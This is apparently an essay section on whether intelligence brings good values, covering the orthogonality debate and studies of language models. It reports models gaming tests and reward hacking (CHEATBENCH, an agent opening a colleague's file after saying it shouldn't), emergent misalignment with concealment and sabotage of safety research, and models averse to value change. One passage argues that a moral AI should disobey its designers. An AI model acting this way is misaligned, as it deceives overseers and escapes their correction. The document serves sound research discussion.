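Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raised a problem that doesn't require any of the four premises. The usual argument that AI could cause human extinction starts from two claims. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think both claims are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

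When people argue that a superintelligence would escape human control, they have in mind general intelligence like a person's, but greater. When they argue that it could have any goal, they have in mind *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes its meaning between the two claims, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The argument needs a single kind of intelligence that makes both claims true, and Müller and Cannon doubt that there is one:

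| Kind of intelligence | Could it escape human control? | Could it go with any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Doubtful | Yes |
| General | Yes | Doubtful |

People can think about their goals, decide that some are not worth having, and act differently. Even someone brought up to value nothing except paperclips could do this. A superintelligence with general intelligence is supposed to exceed people in virtually every intellectual domain, so it should be able to do this too. Müller and Cannon argue that orthogonality, applied to general intelligence, denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, and that this denial would need substantial new arguments to support it. They don't claim that a superintelligence would be sure to become more ethical.

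The argument works no better with instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero is superhuman at finding good moves, but it threatens nobody, because it can't consider anything beyond the board. Omohundro's imagined chess robot is dangerous only because it can consider things beyond the board. Müller and Cannon call the set of things a system treats as relevant its *frame*, and they regard moving between frames as an essential part of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realize that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

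Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem of fighting and staying alive stays much the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that could defeat humanity would need to think like the general. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can redefine its problems so freely could never question its own goals.

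To show how odd this would be, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. To be a threat, it must be able to have thoughts like these:

- It could win by bribing its human opponent with money from a bank robbery.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
- Killing everyone would improve its chances of winning.

But according to Müller and Cannon, people who accept the usual argument must also suppose that these thoughts are inaccessible to it:

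- Winning by better play is more honorable than winning by bribery.
- It is responsible for what it does.
- Dominating the world would mean suppressing others, which may cause suffering and violate their rights.
- Killing everyone is bad, other things being equal.
- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Stabbing someone hurts them, which is a reason not to do it.
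- Some things matter more than winning at Go.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.
- Some goals are better than others.
- More overall utility is better than less.

The boundary between the lists looks arbitrary to them, because a system that can work out that bank robbery is relevant to Go should also be able to work out that other people's suffering is relevant to whether it should rob the bank.

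Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that could repair the usual argument. The first is that no goal is really better than any other, so a superintelligence would discover nothing by reflecting on its goals. The second is that a superintelligence could see that its goals were wrong and still have no motivation to change them. They think either assumption would need a defense, which people who warn of AI risk have not provided. Müller and Cannon also accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage, and that the risk of extinction is worth investigating in case they are mistaken.

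Their example of the general doesn't quite support their conclusion. A general who gives up a battle to win the war changes the plan but still aims for victory. Questioning that goal would mean asking whether the war is just, and many gifted generals have won wars without worrying about that. To overpower humanity, a system would need to be very flexible about its plans, but it wouldn't obviously need to question its final goals, even if it were capable of doing so.

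### How a paperclip maximizer would judge its own goal

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon using Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways such a system might fail to improve its goals, and Häggström examined each.

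Häggström argued that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because people can and a superintelligence by definition has every relevant intellectual ability that people have. He also argued that if it revised its goals, it would act on the new ones, since he defines a system's goals as whatever it acts to achieve. He thought that in practice it would very likely think about its instrumental goals and would sometimes think about its final goal too, though how often is an open question that may depend on its design.

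That leaves the possibility that the system would reflect on its final goal and keep it, which Häggström thought would nearly always happen. Suppose the system wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. If it expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and a million by switching, it will keep its goal, even though it fully understands the alternative.

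The same standard can occasionally favor a change of goal. Häggström imagined a still more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximizer and can read its goals. If the maximizer refuses to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal, the more powerful AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the more powerful AI will make and maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximizer rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom described a less violent case, in which an agent adopts keeping its word as a final goal so that others who can inspect its goals will trust it enough to make deals. The agent would then have something a little like a conscience, but only toward those whose trust was useful to it.

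Häggström's treatment of AlphaGo+++ depends on two meanings of "accessible". In the first sense, a thought is accessible to a system if the system can consider whether it is true. Everything on Müller and Cannon's second list is accessible to a superintelligence in this sense, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply otherwise. In the second sense, a thought is accessible if the system can conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence can make some thoughts less accessible in this sense, since a more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese.

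Whether AlphaGo+++ should conclude that killing everyone has negative utility depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone without affecting the number of wins has zero utility, and the conclusion is false. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the system can reach that conclusion, but its goal is to win at Go, so the conclusion gives it no reason to act differently.

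Häggström therefore sees no intelligence in ethical reflection beyond the instrumental kind. He suggests that people try out different aims in life partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, and that a machine's refusal to change its goals could be a sign that it is clear about them. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends orthogonality differently. It accepts that questioning a goal differs from pursuing it, but calls the questioning "wisdom" and denies that intelligence implies it. This nearly grants Müller and Cannon's distinction under another name. The paper leaves open whether a system could become broad enough to overpower humanity without acquiring some of that wisdom.

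Häggström's mechanism is convincing for an agent that has one clear final goal and judges everything by it. It is less clear what would happen to an agent with many vague and conflicting goals, as people have. Someone who values both honesty and success may reflect on a profitable lie and come to care more about honesty. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. But hunger strikers show that people can put a cause above even these drives. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence's goals would be more like a paperclip maximizer's or ours.

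Even if such a system revised its goals, they would not necessarily improve. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes what an AI wants from what it wants to want. A person who is ashamed of being cruel already wants to be kind, so reflection tends to make that person kinder. What an AI wants to want could be as strange as its other goals, and reflection would then lead it to equally strange goals.

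### What Häggström concedes

Häggström's argument assumes that a system can keep whatever final goal it started with. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could not come to recognize a worthier goal. Häggström answered that such a system would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something better. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he was defending.

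They might be impossible if moral realism is true, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, and anyone who learns it must act on it. Häggström calls this combination, which amounts to the four premises above, the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He grants that most of his reasoning would fail if it held. He is skeptical of it but can't rule it out.

Häggström argues that the danger remains anyway. Let $p$ be the probability that the Tall Order is true, and $q$ the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe if it is false. The total risk is then at least $(1-p)\,q$. If $q$ is 10% and $p$ is 30%, the risk is at least 7%. These figures are illustrative, though Häggström put his own overall estimate for the next hundred years at around 10%. One would have to be nearly certain of several disputed philosophical claims at once to consider the risk negligible on these grounds.

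The truth could also lie between the two extremes. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that we picture a system's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the system reflects, until it settles. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right. There might instead be a moderate number of places where it could settle, some good for people and some terrible, and its starting point would determine which one it reached. The system's makers would then have some influence over its final values but could not simply choose them.

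### Moral truth may not be on our side

Suppose the Tall Order is true, and a superintelligence discovers the moral truth and acts on it. It still might not share human values, because human morality may be wrong. People accepted slavery for thousands of years. If a slave-owning society had built such a machine, the machine would have defied its makers, and most people today would be glad. Our own morality may contain errors just as serious. *Against Coercion* (2026) concludes more generally that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow the objective values whether or not its designers want it to, and will be obliged to disobey instructions that conflict with those values.

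Human morality also tends to favor humans. Humans kill tens of billions of animals a year for food, and most people think this is acceptable or don't think about it. If an animal's suffering matters as much as a similar amount of human suffering, a moral machine might take control from humanity to protect animals, much as the police take dogs away from a cruel owner.

The consequences could be worse than losing control. In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered what would happen if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which says to maximize pleasure minus suffering. A machine that followed it would have strong reason to turn all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are surely not that arrangement, so the machine would kill us for the material. Bostrom suggested a compromise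 that would reserve the Milky Way for people and leave about a hundred billion other galaxies for hedonium. But a strict utilitarian machine would have no moral reason to give up even the tiny fraction of possible pleasure this would sacrifice.

Müller and Cannon say that human extinction might be ethically best, though they don't endorse this view. They add that if it were, we should probably not call it a risk. But people who would die or lose their children could reasonably call it a risk, whichever moral theory was correct.

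A machine that followed a different moral theory could treat people better and still surprise them. Kant thought we must never treat rational beings merely as means, which would presumably protect us from being turned into hedonium. He also thought it wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. A machine that agreed with him on both points would be safer than a utilitarian one, but few people would say it shared their values.

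A machine's claim to have found moral truth would also be hard to verify. Moral realists disagree radically about what the moral truths are, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that realism provides no way to check whether a system has found them or has only reproduced a biased sample of human behavior. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) says that a superintelligence would be more likely than people to discover objective moral facts, if there are any, but that most people might find its judgments alien or even incomprehensible. If it claimed that morality required it to rule us, we might be unable to tell whether it was right, mistaken or using morality as an excuse.

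A machine could also come to share human values without discovering any moral truths. *Against Coercion* describes how an AI could adopt the values that evolved in humans as part of its own worldview. Most people acquire their morality in a similar way, from parents and neighbors, long before they can follow an argument for it.

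## Do moral values rise with ability in people and in trained models?

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true and a highly intelligent mind could have terrible goals, more intelligent people and more capable models might still usually behave better. Researchers have looked for this pattern in both, and their results depend on whether they measure moral knowledge or moral conduct.

### Clever people and moral reasoning

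Psychologists often measure moral reasoning with the Defining Issues Test. Test-takers read dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and judge which considerations matter most. They score higher if they emphasize general principles over, say, the risk of getting caught. In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?*, Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) found that adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability outscored peers of average ability, and even college freshmen four or five years older.

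Their advantage seemed to come from verbal ability, and Sanders and colleagues could not confirm that the test measures anything else. Someone who reads well can tell a sophisticated moral argument from a crude one. That is a kind of moral knowledge, but it doesn't imply that they would act morally, for example by returning a lost wallet.

Psychologists often study conduct using the "dark triad" of personality traits. Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate others and a lack of firm moral standards. Narcissism is a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate, and psychopathy combines a lack of remorse and empathy with antisocial behavior. One hypothesis is that intelligent people have more of these traits because they can exploit others and get away with it. Another is that less intelligent people have more of them because they manipulate others to make up for not succeeding in more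 respectable ways.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) found no support for either hypothesis. It combined 48 samples totaling 10,313 participants, excluding prisoners and psychiatric patients. The average correlations between intelligence and the three Dark Triad traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03.

In *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (2022), Michels reached a similar conclusion from 143 studies. Intelligence had a correlation of 0.02 with both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Its correlation with psychopathy was −0.075, so we should expect someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy to score about two IQ points below average. This small correlation came mostly from the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy. Superficial charm and the tendency to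 manipulate people seemed to have no connection with intelligence.

A few results point to a stronger link. When Michels pooled the raw data from seven studies, with 966 people, the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence was −0.32, though Michels considered the larger analysis more credible. The organization Clearer Thinking surveyed 701 people and found correlations with IQ of −0.20 for narcissism and −0.24 for sadism, but −0.02 for Machiavellianism. Many of these studies relied on self-reports, and manipulative people have little reason to answer honestly. Still, none of this evidence suggests that intelligence predicts much about how people treat others.

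### Crime and cooperation

Intelligence has a clearer relationship with crime. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) report in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…* that research has consistently found that people with lower cognitive ability are more likely to be violent, even after adjusting for ethnicity, parents' characteristics and childhood socioeconomic position. They warned that low ability may not be the cause, because socioeconomic differences are hard to measure. Something about a family could both lower its children's test scores and lead them into crime. Cleverer offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction, and cleverer people often have more to lose by going to prison, which gives them a reason other than conscience to obey the law.

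The best evidence that intelligence improves conduct comes from experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets \$3 if both cooperate and \$1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets \$5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does.

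Repeating the game changes this. Suppose there is a 75% chance of another round after each one, and the other player will cooperate until someone defects and never again afterward. The average total from cooperating throughout is

$$\frac{3}{1-0.75} = 12$$

while the average total from defecting throughout is

$$5 + 0.75\times\frac{1}{1-0.75} = 8$$

so a player who thinks ahead will cooperate.

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos had people play repeated games in groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. They found that intelligence had a large positive effect on cooperation in the long run. An earlier version of the paper, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), reports that both kinds of group began with similar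 rates of cooperation, which then rose to almost 100% in the more intelligent groups and fell in the less intelligent ones.

This benefit of intelligence is real, but it may have more to do with self-interest than with morality. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation, because the more intelligent players trusted partners of lower ability less. They also tested a game in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. When the stakes of this disagreement were low, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

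This cooperation depends on the other player's ability to retaliate, as does the self-interested kindness that Fox and Shulman warned against relying on. If the other player had to keep cooperating whatever happened, defecting in every round would earn an average of \$20, compared with \$12 for cooperating. A system that could overpower humanity would be in roughly this position.

### Knowing what is wrong without caring

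Most of the evidence, with some exceptions, suggests that people with strong psychopathic traits know what is wrong but are not moved by it. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. Another study reports its main finding in its title, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*.

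People with psychopathic traits may not have completely intact moral knowledge. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some people whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with psychopathic traits differ from other people both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

The results also depend on which moral questions people are asked. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard moral dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. When the researchers asked separately about causing emotional distress and causing physical harm, psychopathic traits did affect people's judgments. The paper also describes a theory that most people learn not to hurt others because they find others' distress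 unpleasant, while people with psychopathic traits lack much of this reaction and so don't learn to avoid causing distress. This gives some support to Railton's suggestion that responding to evidence and responding to ethically relevant facts depend on each other. But the connection seems to depend on emotion, which a machine could lack however well it reasoned.

All the participants in these studies had human brains, and nearly all were raised by people who cared for them and taught them not to hurt others. The near-zero correlations therefore only describe how values vary with intelligence among people who already have much in common. Very few people at any level of intelligence want to exterminate humanity, so intelligence is probably not what prevents it. A machine without human emotions or a human childhood could have values far outside the human range, and studies of people can't show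 whether greater intelligence would bring its values closer to ours.

### Moral knowledge and conduct in language models

Language models have no bodies or childhoods, but they learn from text written by people who had both. We might therefore expect more capable models to know more about human morality, and they do. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the same method used to find a general factor in people's test scores. They then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on various tests of safety and ethics.

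Models' scores on ETHICS, a test of how well they recognize ordinary moral considerations, had a correlation of 0.82 with their capability. This is about as high as the correlation between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Moral knowledge in these models was hardly distinct from general ability, just as moral reasoning was hardly distinct from verbal ability in the adolescents Sanders and colleagues studied.

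More capable models knew more about right and wrong but behaved somewhat worse in tests of conduct. MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games, measures how much an agent seeks power and causes harm. Good conduct in these games had a correlation of −0.50 with capability. Avoiding sycophancy, the habit of giving users the answer they seem to want, had a correlation of −0.67 with capability.

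This doesn't show that greater ability makes models behave worse. The models' MACHIAVELLI scores differed very little, so the correlation mostly reflects the order of nearly equal scores. A more capable model may also be more sycophantic because it is better at working out what the user wants to hear. Ren and colleagues warned against assuming that every test of conduct would give the same result. But their findings do show that a rising score for moral knowledge is poor evidence that conduct is improving.

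### Do models' preferences become more coherent?

A model could know a lot about morality and have no stable preferences of its own. To look for such preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted a model in which each event has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers:

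$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The left side is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, and $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted these utilities better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers event A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three events, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. These models also chose the highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

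Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More encouragingly, larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force. They were also more averse to having their values changed, as one would expect from Häggström's argument about final goals, though Mazeika and colleagues did not find that current models actively resist such changes.

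A slight bias can appear as an enormous exchange rate between lives if a model's choices depend little on the number of people saved. The researchers calculated GPT-4o's exchange rate rather than asking for it, and they assumed that the utility of saving $N$ people has the form $a\ln N + b$. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that $a$ is 0.1 for both countries, $b$ is 0.23 higher for Japan, and the denominator in the formula for choices is 1. The model would then choose to save one Japanese person over one American only 59% of the time. But because $0.1\times\ln 10$ is also about 0.23, saving ten Americans would have the same utility as saving one Japanese person.

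The models also had to answer with only "A" or "B", so they couldn't say that the lives were equally valuable. A model gives up nothing by choosing between two sentences, so its answers may not predict what it would do as an agent. A person's answers to a questionnaire about hypothetical disasters have the same weakness.

Even if the preferences are real, they can be coherent without being morally good. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have perfectly coherent preferences. The experiment suggests that more capable models come closer to having goals, but whether those goals are good depends on something other than ability, such as training. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly based on profiles from US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, even in situations that the retraining hadn't covered.

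### From insecure code to robbing banks

Training can also make a model's values worse. In 2025, in a study that *Nature* later published, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, paired with answers containing security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

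Models trained on secure answers to the same requests didn't become malicious, and neither did models trained on the insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Writing insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the change. The model became malicious when the code implied that the assistant was harming someone who trusted it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect at OpenAI after training models on other kinds of bad advice, such as advice about health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause it. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance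 advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

In another experiment, a model also became misaligned after writing its own answers and receiving a higher reward when they were wrong. The reward was only a number, so the model had no bad answers or examples of malice to copy. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took this as a sign that the training drew on something already in the model.

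They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into patterns that researchers can try to interpret. One pattern, which they called the "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model suppressed them. Some models' written reasoning referred to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

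These experiments separate values from ability more cleanly than any study of people could. The same network gives decent or villainous advice depending on a fairly small amount of training, or on the strength of one internal pattern, and its answers remain fluent and relevant. When it gives villainous advice, it probably still contains the information that robbing banks is wrong, since answering like a villain requires information about what a villain would do.

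They also show that values can spread from a narrow domain. Bad advice about brakes has little in common with opinions about who should rule the world, so this resembles the far transfer that psychologists have mostly failed to find in people. Such transfer can also improve a model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and removed the misalignment by training it on only 200 harmless examples. This worked even when the examples had nothing to do with ethics. But the values that spread are whatever the training implies about the assistant's character, so they aren't guaranteed to be good.

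### Learning to cheat

The fine-tuning experiments used deliberately bad data, which no developer would use to build a real product. Reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, is a more realistic cause of the same problem. Developers often reward models for writing code that passes automatic tests, and a model may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

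In November 2025 Anthropic published a study in which it gave a model documents describing such tricks, and the model then learned to cheat in this way on programming tasks of the kind the company uses in real training. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as concealing its aims and sabotaging AI safety research. When Anthropic told the model in its training instructions that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. As with insecure code written for a security class, the other misbehavior seemed to depend on whether the model's behavior was a betrayal.

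Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a milder effect. Models that learned to hack their rewards on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, but not broadly malicious. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on the model and how it was trained.

When a language model learns to win contests by cheating, its wins show skill, but the learning could also change its values. AlphaZero did not face this risk because it had learned nothing about people and so had no examples of bad character to imitate.

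### Do abler agents cheat less?

*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often current AI agents cheat when they get the chance. In one task, an agent is in a tournament where players use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. Data attached to the photograph reveals where a file containing the answer is stored. The agent is cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices this data. Other tasks include proving mathematical conjectures, writing stories and playing chess.

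The nine agents' overall scores, averaged across ten task categories, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. All nine are highly capable, so differences in ability seem unlikely to explain such a wide range. Differences in training are a more plausible explanation.

Newer models also don't consistently cheat more or less than older ones. On matched tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less often than newer models from the same companies. This was partly because they found fewer of the clues, but they also cheated less often after finding one. Even so, GPT-5 cheated on 95% of the photograph tasks. Among Anthropic's models, the newer one cheated less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 11% of the time on average across nine categories, compared with about 49% for the older Opus 5.

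Some agents clearly recognized that an action was wrong and took it anyway. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After a checker rejected seven of its designs, it searched for the files of a colleague whose designs had passed. It wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, and then it opened the file.

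Adding a short reminder to the instructions greatly changed how much some agents cheated but had much less effect on others. The table shows their overall cheating scores in percent.

| Agent | No reminder | Told to do its own work | Told "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 16 | 13 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | 22 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 80 | 59 |

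GPT-6 Astra could evidently recognize cheating, since two words were almost enough to stop it. It may have failed to recognize that the rule applied, or it may have disregarded the rule until someone mentioned it. An honest person doesn't need a reminder before every exam, but people may also look at a file if nobody has told them it is off limits.

The tasks also made cheating unusually tempting, and in several of them honest work could not succeed. For example, the checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejected the correct number of pieces and accepted only a false number hidden in the files. The scores are therefore better evidence of how agents behave when honest effort keeps failing than of how often they cheat in ordinary use. Phan and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't prove honesty either, because it shows only that an agent passed up these particular opportunities.

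### Values learned from human text

There is still a good case for optimism about models that learn from human writing. Unlike a chess program, they start with a detailed picture of what people value. Developers don't have to define kindness or honesty from scratch, because the training text already contains millions of descriptions of both. They can then use *character training*, further training that encourages a model to behave like a particular kind of person, such as a helpful and honest assistant.

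Training of this general kind works to a degree. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested a small model that had learned to act as an assistant, and a judge rated more than 95% of its answers as aligned, even on questions chosen to bring out bad behavior. Safety training may also provide some protection against later bad influences. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues rewarded models for wrong answers, models without safety training became considerably more misaligned than models with it. (Safety training made no meaningful difference when the models learned by imitating bad answers instead.)

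The good behavior can be fragile, though. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, the small model gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that such training does broad but uneven damage. Using the model's internal activity before the training, they could partly predict which questions would bring out bad answers afterward. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly identified the relevant persona in a model before it was trained to misbehave.

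This persona probably comes from human text as well. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied the internal patterns that control misalignment in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single pattern in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the sources of these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

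A model trained on a vast range of human writing has learned about cruelty as well as kindness and can imitate either. Such a model may be less alien than a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, but people have also written admiringly about conquerors. The character a model adopts depends on its later training, in which developers can reward only the behavior they can check. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic tried to reward honesty in one training run and had to undo part of the training after its agents learned to earn the reward by adding excessive disclaimers.
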